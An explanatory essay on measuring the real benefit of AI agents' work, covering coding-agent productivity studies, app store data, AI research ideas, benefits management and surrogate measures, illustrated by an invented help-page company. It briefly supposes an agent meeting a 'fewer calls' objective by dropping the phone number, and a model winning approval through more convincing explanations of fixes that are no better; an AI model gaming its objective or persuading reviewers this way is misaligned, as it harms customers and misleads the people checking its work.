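Autonomous agents have no release figure because they could not publish a release themselves.

In a comparison across years, anything else that changed for all developers in the meantime can look like an effect of the tool. To test for this, and for busy spells, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a software-packaging tool that may itself help developers, raised them by 23%. Supervised agents raised them by 109%, so most of the agents' effect is probably real.

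The last column adds up effects from different people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so the 17.3-fold increase in lines of code does not describe any one developer in the study. Each figure is also an average of individual percentages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to an increase of about 90%, or 1.9 times as many commits.

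The release figures come from a much smaller group, because a percentage change requires earlier releases to compare against. Only 2,800 of the 17,346 developers who adopted Claude Code, a supervised agent, had published any in the weeks before. The effect on releases was 29% for this tool and close to zero for two others. A release count also doesn't measure how much each release contains, so a team that put twice as many improvements into each version on the same schedule would show no gain. The fall from 2.8 to 1.3 may therefore overstate how much of the extra work failed to reach users.

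Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the two are like nuts and bolts, and extra bolts are useless without nuts. An estimate of 0.25 is close to that, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work.

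In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next stage grows by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1% and human work is not yet in short supply. The estimates are σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3, and θ = 0.75. For autocomplete, *A* starts at 3.28, the measured growth in lines of code. The formula predicts 54% more files and, after four more steps, 9% more releases. The measured figures are 51% and 10%. Even if the amount of code grew without limit, the next stage would grow by only 59%. The company with the help pages would face the same limit if its support staff had to approve every new page, because an agent that wrote ten times as many pages would mostly lengthen the queue for approval.

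The good fit is not strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose both numbers to match the autocomplete data and assumed that they are the same at every stage. They also call the model highly stylised. Supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts, probably because the agents help with those stages directly. The bottleneck may therefore move as agents take over more of the review. For now, Demirer suggests that companies shift resources to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

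### More apps, but no more use

Software can be released even if nobody wants it. For a measure closer to users, Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play declined for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered modestly. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

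The researchers then totaled the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's and Chrome's. The totals stayed flat on Apple's and Google's stores and continued to fall on Chrome's. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings on Apple's store rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

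One explanation is that the additional apps are poor. AI makes it easy to produce an app that a store will accept, but developers still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want. The other is that people have limited time, and search rankings and recommendations can't promote everything, so even good apps would get fewer users each as their number grew. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters for evaluation because an expert could spot a poor app on the day of delivery, but a good app that nobody finds would pass inspection, as the grocery chain's tills did.

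The software may also need more time to gain users. The researchers date the start of agentic coding to February 2025, so there is little more than a year of data, and developers often need several versions to find an audience.

The paper also argues that the extra apps can't have helped people by matching their tastes more closely, because fewer of them reach even a small audience. On Apple's store, the share of apps that got at least ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, but the number of new apps at least doubled over a slightly longer period, so the number that found a modest audience probably did not fall. Some people may well have found an app that suits them better, and neither ratings nor downloads would measure how much they gained. App store data also leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which many agents work on.

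### From promising ideas to tested ones

In research, this gap can appear earlier, because people often judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In a previous experiment, expert reviewers rated ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), by the same group, tested whether that advantage remained after people carried out the ideas.

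They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from their preferred topics to turn into a project. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. All concerned ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, reviewed the papers and code and gave scores from 1 to 10.

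| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Stricter second-round reviewers can't explain this, because they would have marked down both groups, and the human ideas' scores barely changed on three of the measures. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but when each idea is counted as one average score, the lead is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's early advantage disappeared, but it doesn't show that the AI's ideas were worse. A draw with expert researchers is also a respectable result for a model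 from 2024.

Most of the drop seems to have come from reviewers having more to judge once the experiments were done. Beforehand, they had to imagine the results, and some said their score assumed the method would work. Afterwards, they could see the actual results, along with missing comparisons, weak measures and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate the model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out had to use an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised that choice. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, but Si and colleagues found the same gap after excluding those six.

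Researchers working on human ideas spent 113 hours on average, against 94 for those working on AI ideas, which may have helped the human ideas a little. The sample is also small, and prompting methods are unusually quick to test. More importantly for the question of benefit, the final score is a reviewer's opinion based on real results, and it doesn't measure whether other researchers later used the method.

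Testing 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of expert work, and AI can produce ideas far faster than experts can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one, and many wanted help checking what AI produces. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory, where many hypotheses wait to be tested.

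These are scientists' own estimates, in a study by researchers mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI tools. The survey did not follow any hypothesis to a result. A backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a laboratory with fifty hypotheses and time to test five may do better than one with only five, if it picks well. But Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores before the experiments were mostly a weak guide to the scores afterwards. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less once they saw the results.

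## State the expected benefit before the agent starts

A company that gives work to an agent expects some gain from it, but often nobody records that expectation in a form that can be checked a year later. Companies that use benefits realization management define each benefit before a project starts, make a named person answerable for it, and keep tracking it after the project ends. Mostly British consultancies and business schools developed the method in the 1990s because large IT projects kept failing to deliver the expected benefits (Breese, Jenner and colleagues, *Benefits management*, 2015).

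*Managing the Realization of Business Benefits from IT Investments* (Peppard, Ward and Daniel, 2007) describes a bank that spent $10 million on a system for managing customer relationships. The bank expected to keep more customers, sell them more products and spend less on marketing. The system arrived on time, on budget and to specification, but three years later the bank had seen few of these gains. Its managers knew what they wanted but hadn't worked out which staff would need to work differently, or how.

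Peppard and colleagues begin a project with seven questions, none of them about technology. Why must the organisation improve? What improvements are possible? What would each stakeholder gain, and how will anyone measure it? Who owns each benefit? What has to change before each benefit is possible? Who will make each change? How and when can they make it?

### The help pages in numbers

The invented company with the help pages has 100,000 customers, who each make an average of 0.22 support calls a month. The company spends £6 on each of these 22,000 calls, or £132,000 a month. An agent rewrites all 400 help pages in three weeks, and every page passes a checklist for accuracy, readability and working links. The rewrite costs £30,000, and keeping the pages up to date costs another £2,000 a month.

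The company wants 15% fewer calls by month 12. That would be 3,300 fewer calls a month, worth £19,800, or £17,800 after upkeep. To set this target, the company had support staff record the reason for every call for several weeks. About 30% of calls concerned problems that a good page could solve, and the company guessed that half of those callers would use the page instead of calling.

The work could fall well short of this target and still be worth doing. To pay for upkeep and recover the £30,000 within a year, the company needs an average of 750 fewer calls a month, a reduction of about 3.4%. If the company doesn't write down both figures in advance, a 10% reduction might look like a failure because it missed the target, or a 2% reduction might look like a success because calls fell.

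### Who gains and who loses

Before choosing a measure, the company lists everyone the new pages could affect. The finance director gains if support costs fall. Customers with a common problem gain if they can fix it while the support desk is closed. Customers with an unusual problem may lose if the pages don't cover it and the telephone number is harder to find. Support staff may welcome fewer repetitive calls, but the remaining calls will be harder, and managers may cut shifts. The editor will have to maintain 400 pages that no colleague wrote.

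The Teal Book, the current manual of the UK government's project delivery profession, sorts gains and losses by who receives them: the public body making the proposal, other public bodies, households, businesses, or other organisations such as charities. Companies can also use these categories to check that they have considered outsiders. Here, one outsider is the firm that makes the company's routers, because some customers will call the manufacturer if they can't find the company's telephone number.

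### Drawing the network backwards

The benefits dependency network is a diagram that links an investment's objective to everything that has to happen first. John Ward and Elizabeth Daniel described it in a 2006 book, and Peppard and colleagues explain how to build one. The team starts with the objective on the right and works left, adding the benefits that would meet it, the changes in people's work that would produce those benefits, and finally the technology that would make the changes possible. The table gives the same steps for the help pages, from top to bottom.

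| Step | The help pages |
|---|---|
| Objective | Spend less on support without losing customers |
| Benefit | 3,300 fewer calls a month by month 12 |
| Lasting changes in how people work | Customers try the pages before they call; support staff send callers a link to the right page; managers schedule fewer hours on the phones; product teams tell the editor when a feature changes |
| One-off changes that make these possible | The web team redirects old links and updates the search; managers train support staff on the new pages; the company appoints an editor |
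| Output | 400 rewritten pages |

The agent produces only the bottom row. The bank in Peppard and colleagues' example had the equivalent of the bottom row and the top two rows, but little in between.

Working backwards can also show that a project is unnecessary. A British health trust with five hospitals was considering a new system to coordinate its beds. While drawing the network, its staff discovered that all five already used the same IT system but followed different procedures. They made the procedures consistent, which raised capacity by 15%, and spent the $600,000 meant for the new system on medical equipment. A chemical company drew networks for all the IT projects in its two-year plan and found that nearly half were unlikely to produce any worthwhile benefit.

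Much agent work probably starts with the technology, when a company has access to a capable agent and looks for things it could do. In such cases, Peppard and colleagues draw the network from left to right and recommend a pilot to test the size of the benefit and the changes people would have to make, as well as whether the technology works. They advise against the investment if the team still can't complete the network after the pilot.

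### Writing the profile

A benefit profile is a short document that describes one benefit in enough detail to check later. The Teal Book's version records the measure, baseline, target, timescale, assumptions, dependencies and risks, and the benefit's owner has to agree to them. In NATS's *Session 3 Benefits Work Book* (2025), training material from Britain's main air traffic control company, profiles also describe disbenefits. A full profile for the help pages could read as follows.

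| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Customers solve more problems without calling, so support costs less |
| Measure | Support calls per customer per month, from the telephone system's records |
| Baseline | 0.22, the average for the year before the rewrite (22,000 calls a month) |
| Target and date | 0.187 in month 12 (18,700 calls) |
| Expected path | 825 fewer calls in month 3, 1,650 in month 6 and 2,475 in month 9 |
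| Value | £19,800 a month at the target, or £17,800 after upkeep |
| Cost | £30,000, then £2,000 a month |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Assumptions | A page could solve the problem behind 30% of calls; half of those callers will use it |
| Dependencies | Redirected links, updated search, trained support staff, an editor |
| Disbenefits | Some customers give up and leave; support staff get harder calls |
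| Limit | The monthly cancellation rate must not rise above its average for the year before |
| Owner of the limit | Head of customer retention |
| Reporting | Monthly, to the finance director |

The measure is calls per customer because the number of customers can change. If the company grew to 120,000 customers and met its target rate, it would receive 22,440 calls a month, more than it received before the rewrite.

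The expected path matters because benefits usually build up gradually. *FCRM Portfolio*, a profile template for British flood-risk projects, counts only the improvement achieved by each year. If the company's saving grows evenly, as in the profile, it will be worth £128,700 over the first year, or £74,700 after subtracting the £30,000 and a year's upkeep. A manager who multiplied the target by twelve would wrongly expect £237,600 before costs.

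The baseline is the one entry the company may be unable to fill in later. Call records will probably survive the rewrite, but nobody can go back and time how long customers spent searching the old pages. Government Project Delivery's *Benefits management in government* describes a team that watched social care staff at work and interviewed them before digital records were introduced, so that it could later show how much time the new records saved.

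A profile can also contain an inflated target. Peppard and colleagues cite a survey of large British companies in which 47% admitted overstating benefits to get approval for IT projects. At a major British bank, managers personally sign the business case for each benefit, and the promised amount becomes part of their own future targets. That gives them a reason to avoid inflated figures, but also a reason to promise too little.

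### A person has to own the benefit

The Teal Book requires each benefit to have an owner, a named person with enough authority or expertise to make it happen, who reports on it after the project closes. Owners often manage the operation that will use the result. If the right manager isn't in place yet, someone else can own the benefit temporarily. The manual also warns against giving one person too many benefits.

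An agent can't fill this role. It could count the calls every month, but it would have no power over shifts, and nobody could hold it to account for a shortfall. Peppard and colleagues argue similarly that IT staff on human project teams can't be accountable for business benefits, because only the managers and users can change how the business works.

*Realising benefits in public IT projects* (Holgeid, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022), a study of ten Norwegian projects, found that benefit owners were most effective when they had a strong mandate, knew the field and could draw attention to the benefit. The head of customer support meets these conditions for the help pages. But that person could also reach the target by making the telephone number hard to find, so the profile makes someone else the owner of the limit on cancellations.

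An agent may also know only what its written brief contains. A human writer who spent three weeks at the company would probably talk to the support desk, hear which questions come up every day, and learn that older customers like to call. The company has to put this information in the agent's brief or give the agent access to it. The brief should include the main reasons for calls, the kinds of customers who read the pages, and the objective. If the stated objective is only "fewer calls", the agent can meet it by leaving out the telephone number. The company can require the number on every page and add this to the checklist, so that the grader catches at least one likely disbenefit before it affects customers.

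Even with the agent, people still need to change how they work. The £6 average cost of a call is mostly wages, so if 3,300 calls disappear and the same staff work the same hours, the company's spending hardly falls. The College of Policing's *Appendix* on types of benefit separates cash-releasing benefits, such as an actual budget cut, from efficiency gains that have a monetary value but release no cash. The £19,800 is a cash-releasing benefit only if a manager schedules fewer hours. If support staff use the time to help customers with difficult problems, that may be just as valuable, but the finance director should know in advance not to expect the cash.

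### When stakeholders disagree or the benefit has no number

The Teal Book tells teams to check early whether stakeholders share a view of success or have different expectations that must be balanced. For public investments, it tells officials to balance them by comparing benefits and costs for British society as a whole. A saving for one department therefore doesn't count as a gain if households lose more than the department saves. Officials must count the hours households lose, though people can still disagree about how much an hour is worth.

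A company has no such rule, so it can easily end up counting only its own savings. It could put a value on customers' time, or it could limit the harm to customers regardless of the saving, as the help-page profile does with cancellations. A limit is easier to agree on because nobody has to decide how many annoyed customers one pound is worth. The limit also protects the company here. If each customer brings in £20 a month after costs, losing 890 customers, fewer than one in a hundred, would offset the whole £17,800 saving.

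But cancellations are a crude measure of harm. Customers with a year left on their contracts can't easily leave, and others may stay because switching is a nuisance. Some of them will have given up on a problem and gone without the service they pay for. To find them, the company would have to contact customers who read a page and didn't call, and ask whether they fixed the problem. The benefit to customers is the part least likely to be achieved. Holgeid and colleagues' ten projects achieved benefits inside the organisation most fully and benefits to society least fully.

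Some benefits can't be priced or quantified. Customers may trust the company more when its pages openly describe known faults, and support staff may enjoy their work more. The Teal Book still includes such benefits in the appraisal. They need evidence too, and the company can decide in advance what would count. For example, someone outside the support department could interview the staff before the rewrite and ask the same questions six months afterwards. On a much larger scale, the Scottish Government reviewed several kinds of evidence to judge the legacy of the 2014 Commonwealth Games in Glasgow, including effects that were hard to count.

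A company that gives agents hundreds of small jobs a week doesn't have time to write a page about each. Breese accepts in *The weakest link* that organisations may reasonably track only their most important benefits, because many are hard to measure and some depend mainly on outside events. A company could write one profile for each type of job, and for a small job it may be enough to note who should be better off, how to tell, and when to check.

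### Does the method work?

Serra and Kunc (2014), in *Benefits Realisation Management and its influence on project success*, tested whether projects that follow these practices turn out better. They collected 331 survey responses in 2012, 156 about projects in Brazil, 76 in the United States, 63 in Britain and 36 elsewhere. About 77% of the respondents had been project managers. Each respondent picked one project that had ended within the past two years and rated, on a five-point scale, how far it had followed twelve practices, including defining the expected outcomes clearly, approving a business case and monitoring outcomes after the project closed. The same person then rated the project's success from the perspectives of the team, the sponsor and the customer.

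Serra and Kunc used multiple regression to estimate how well each practice predicts success when the other practices are held constant. They combined seven aspects of success, such as budget, schedule and return on investment, into one score. In each of the three countries, the twelve practices together explained 42% to 47% of the variation in this score, a strong association. But when people rated the simple statement that the project was successful, the practices predicted their ratings only in Brazil.

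Part of the strong association is circular. The only practice that predicted the combined score in all three countries was that the project's actual outcomes matched those in the business case. This is itself a result, and it is almost identical to one of the seven aspects of success, so people who agreed with the statement in one part of the questionnaire tended to agree with it in the other.

The four planning practices, which include defining outcomes and making their value measurable, did not significantly predict the combined score in any of the countries. But the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of stating benefits in advance. Taken one at a time, all four practices correlated moderately with the score, from 0.33 to 0.43. If good planning helps by making outcomes more likely to match the plan, a regression that holds this match constant removes that effect from the estimate.

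The main problem is that a survey of perceptions can't show cause, whatever questions it asks. Someone who is pleased with a project may remember its planning as better than it was. A well-run organisation may plan its benefits carefully and also succeed for other reasons, such as having better staff. Many project managers move on when a project closes, so they may not know which benefits it produced. Serra and Kunc acknowledge that their results mainly reflect the project team's point of view.

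Later research has similar weaknesses. In *Benefits management and agile practices in software projects*, Holgeid and Jørgensen surveyed 71 Norwegian software professionals at a seminar in 2018. Projects that respondents thought had benefited the client were more likely to have had a plan for the benefits, a person responsible for them, and new estimates of them during the work. These projects had also released software more often and kept their scope flexible. Holgeid and Jørgensen do not list having a business case among the practices linked to benefits. This fits the view that a statement written at the start does little unless someone keeps using it, but most of the projects had a business case, so any effect would be hard to detect. Only 31% of respondents had quantified the uncertainty of their benefit estimates, compared with 52% for costs.

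*Benefits realisation management* (2025), a dissertation from the University of Pretoria, reviewed 53 publications from the past decade. Most of the research was qualitative, and few studies examined how organisations measure benefits or what the people responsible for those benefits do. Breese and colleagues think the evidence for the method is growing, but report that few organisations follow it throughout a project's life. All four, including Serra, have a long-standing professional interest in the method.

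Agents could make a better test affordable. A company that commissions a hundred substantial jobs a year could choose fifty at random, give each of those a profile and an owner, and track the results of all hundred the same way. If those fifty repaid their costs more often than the other fifty, the profiles would be the likely reason.

Breese's criticism comes from managing government-funded regeneration programmes in Britain, which had to follow what *Benefits realisation management* (Breese, 2012) calls a rigid benefits framework. *The weakest link* describes how people can use the paperwork to justify decisions they have already made. Officials may need to spend a budget before the year ends, or politicians may want to be seen doing something, and someone then writes a benefits case to match. A company whose board has announced that it will use agents everywhere may well do the same. A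 profile written after the decision can still help people track the result, but it is little help in deciding whether to do the work.

Breese also objects that benefit maps rely on chains of cause and effect that hold only in certain conditions. He cites a published map for an international sports complex that assumed strong demand for nearby housing and industrial land. In a recession the land might stay empty, and the map would be wrong. Long chains are fragile even in normal times. If a benefit depends on five links, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, all five will hold only about a third of the time.

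Breese argues that the less certain the benefits are, the more important it is to examine the assumptions behind them. He does not conclude that organisations should give up on the method. For the help pages, the weakest assumption is probably that half of the callers with a solvable problem will use a page instead. The company based its 30% figure on records of real calls, but the 50% figure was a guess. It can start checking that guess within weeks of launching the pages, long before the month 12 figures arrive.

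## Choose early measures that predict the later benefit

The company won't know until month 12 whether its new help pages have cut calls by 15%, but it has to make decisions before then, such as whether to have the agent rewrite another set of pages or to bring the old ones back. A lagging measure is a measure of the benefit itself, available only after the work has been in use for some time. Until then, the company has to rely on a surrogate, an early measure used to predict the later one. A task grade also becomes a surrogate when a company treats a good grade as a sign that the work will produce the later benefit.

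Large online platforms use early measures to make thousands of decisions every year, and most seem to turn out well. The best-known failure of this approach comes from medicine.

### Two drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal without immediate treatment. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. A heart monitor can quickly show whether a drug suppresses them, while finding out whether it saves lives takes a large trial and many months.

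The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) counted deaths among patients who had survived a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers kept only those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave them either a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. Irregular heart rhythms, which doctors had expected the drugs to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on a placebo.

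The surrogate had a sensible biological explanation, and the drugs moved it in the right direction, but they raised deaths instead of lowering them. The researchers could not explain why. Milder problems (fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances) were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who had watched several early measures instead of one might still have been reassured.

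*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to patients with other heart conditions whom the trial never studied. Evidence that a surrogate fails can be as hard to apply to a new setting as evidence that it works.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Prentice proposed a formal definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes it, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that, once you know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. With *A* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome, this is

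P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Prentice stated the condition in terms of the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time, but the idea is the same. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and an effect on the surrogate must change the average outcome.

For extra heartbeats to reliably predict the drugs' effect on survival in CAST, patients with the same number of extra beats would have needed to have the same risk of death whether or not they took a drug. The drugs reduced extra beats, but patients taking them died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

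*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking the main condition requires data on the later outcome for both treated and untreated people, and the purpose of a surrogate is to avoid waiting for that data.

### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the later outcome. Hung and Chen (2026) describe the method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*. The method needs past data that include the later outcome, and a new experiment that so far has only the early measures.

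The analyst first uses the past data to learn the average outcome for people with given early measures *s* and starting characteristics *x*:

h(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

The analyst then applies h to everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages. If chance decided who received the treatment, the predicted effect is

E[h(*S*, *X*) | treated] − E[h(*S*, *X*) | untreated]

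The help-page company can use a simple version with one early measure, the self-service rate, which is the share of help visits not followed by a call within seven days. In past changes to the pages, each extra percentage point was associated with 0.002 fewer monthly calls per customer. The agent's pages raise the rate by 10 points, so the forecast is 0.020 fewer monthly calls per customer, or 2,000 fewer calls a month in total. That would miss the target of 3,300, but it would save £10,000 a month after upkeep and repay the £30,000 cost in three months.

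The method rests on three assumptions, and agent work can break each of them.

The treated and untreated groups must be alike apart from the treatment, after adjusting for known starting characteristics. Random assignment ensures this. But if a manager gives the agent the clearest jobs and leaves the messy ones to staff, the agent's jobs will turn out better regardless of who does them.

Prentice's main condition, surrogacy, requires the early measures to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. An agent that moves a database to new software might pass every speed test and still leave code that is hard to change. If the early measures cover only speed, they miss the extra work that next year's changes will take.

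A surrogate can also fail because a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurement ends, as Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) point out in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*. A surrogate measured in week four reflects only four weeks of exposure. Help pages stay up for years, and if the editor doesn't update them, they will mislead customers in ways that a week-four measurement can't capture.

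Comparability requires the early measures to predict the outcome in the new setting as they did in the past data. Suppose that, when people wrote the help pages, clearly organised pages led to fewer calls because a writer had to understand a problem to explain it clearly. An agent can organise a page clearly even when it has misunderstood the problem, so clear organisation becomes a weaker predictor of fewer calls.

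A hidden cause that affects both the early measure and the later benefit can also distort the estimated link between them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so a comparison of individual subscribers exaggerates how much extra viewing improves retention. A change could even raise total viewing but lower retention, if it greatly increased viewing among loyal subscribers while slightly reducing it among those close to cancelling.

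Bibaut and colleagues propose learning from past experiments that randomly assigned who saw each change. The help-page company should likewise estimate its figure of 0.002 from past experiments that changed its pages. Comparing individual customers would be misleading, because technically confident people solve more problems using the pages but would also call less without them.

### What online platforms have learned

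*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Their typical problem was to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users in six months.

Most of the experts did not consider sign reversals a common problem. They thought published work exaggerates them because they are more interesting to read about. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Changes in the size of an effect are more common. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

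Reversals were more likely with changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing tests where the result depends on how far ahead customers book. Sigerson and colleagues list several examples involving quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Impressions about 0.4% higher after a month | Lower activity after two years |
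| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher after recovering at three months |
| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | More effort spent refining searches | Users came back less often |

In all four cases the early measure counted activity, and a worse product can keep activity high for a while. A company that judges its help pages by page views runs the same risk, because a customer who can't find the answer opens more pages.

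The strongest numerical evidence comes from 200 A/B tests at Netflix, which covered 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared decisions based on 14 days of data with decisions based on 63 days and found that they matched about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions did not merit a launch on either date. The two-week forecast identified 65% of the versions that merited a launch on the two-month data, and 79% of the versions it favored launching also passed at two months. Together, these figures imply that about one version in ten merited a launch, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time. For every 1,000 versions, following the forecast would have meant launching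 about 65 of the 100 good ones and about 17 others, none of which would have been significantly harmful at two months.

Faster tests may still be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same total gain, and the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. A company that can cheaply commission many small agent jobs might also accept missing some good versions so that it can run more tests.

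Netflix's forecast used early values of the measure it was predicting. The workshop's experts agreed that this approach is often hard to beat. They also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why a forecast moved and stop trusting one that nobody can explain. Early values work less well when the outcome is rare, such as a travel booking, or when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one.

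Surrogates also carry over poorly between kinds of change. The experts warned that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading in a test of ranking. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found support for this when they studied how the first 20 days relate to day 55 in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each of about 1,000 measures, they took the 50 past results with the most similar early effects and tested whether these followed a different pattern from the rest. About 77% of the tests were significant at the 5% level. This supports forecasting from similar past experiments, although a significant difference can be small.

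Validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. Even a few can reveal a bad surrogate, but companies tend to stop tests early when the results look terrible, so they have less evidence on how well a surrogate detects harm. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, so the claim that reversals are rare rests partly on the experts' experience. The outcomes are also mostly platform metrics, such as daily users, and a surrogate that predicts them accurately may be weak evidence of whether those users are better off.

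### How far this carries over to agents

The workshop was about recommendation and search systems, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. Platforms run thousands of tests of small changes to one product and measure them all in much the same way, which most users of agents can't do. In one month, a company might ask agents to migrate a database, write a market report and replace 400 help pages. These jobs share no early measure, and the company may have no past job similar enough to learn from. Replacing every help page at once is also closer to a radical change than to the small adjustments platforms usually test.

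The platform evidence applies better to work that agents repeat. A company whose agents fix hundreds of small software faults a month could record how each fix performed in its first week and check six months later whether the fault had returned. It could also test whether its task grades predict later results. They may not always do so, since the reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment were mostly poor at predicting how research ideas would do once someone had tried them.

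Even for repeated work, the relationship between grade and benefit may no longer hold when a company moves its agent to a new model. For instance, if the new model writes more convincing explanations of its fixes, reviewers may approve more of them even though the fixes are no better.

### Why the help-page forecast was wrong

Months later, after allowing for what would have happened anyway, the company finds that the new pages cut calls by 0.008 per customer a month, not 0.020. That is 800 fewer calls a month, worth £2,800 after upkeep. At that rate, the rewrite takes nearly 11 months, instead of three, to repay its cost.

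A less visible contact link could explain the gap. The agent included the telephone number on every page, as the checklist required, but the new pages have a small contact link at the bottom instead of the old button at the top. Customers who can't solve their problem now take longer to find the number. Some find it on their next bill and call in the second week, and others give up, but the self-service rate counts both groups as successes.

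Suppose customers make 20,000 help visits a month. A 10-point rise then means 2,000 more visits counted as successes. The split below is one that would fit both the forecast and the result.

| What the customer did | Visits a month | Counts as self-service | Saves a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave up | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Called after more than seven days | 1,200 | Yes | No |
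| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 |

In past changes, staff had improved the text and left the contact button alone. The self-service rate rose only when more customers solved their problems, and each extra success saved one call. A one-point rise, equal to 200 visits, therefore meant 200 fewer calls, or 0.002 per customer. The agent's pages also raised the rate by making it harder to call. This breaks surrogacy, because the same self-service rate goes with more calls on the new pages than on the old ones.

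A longer window would have caught most of the error. If the company had waited 21 days for a call instead of seven, and the late callers had all called by then, the rate would have risen by only 4 points. At 0.002 a point, the forecast would have been 0.008, which is what the company later found. The short-run version of the target would also have helped. If customers call independently of one another, a monthly total of 22,000 calls varies by chance by only about 150, so a shortfall of 1,200 against the forecast would soon have been noticeable, provided the company allowed for seasonal changes.

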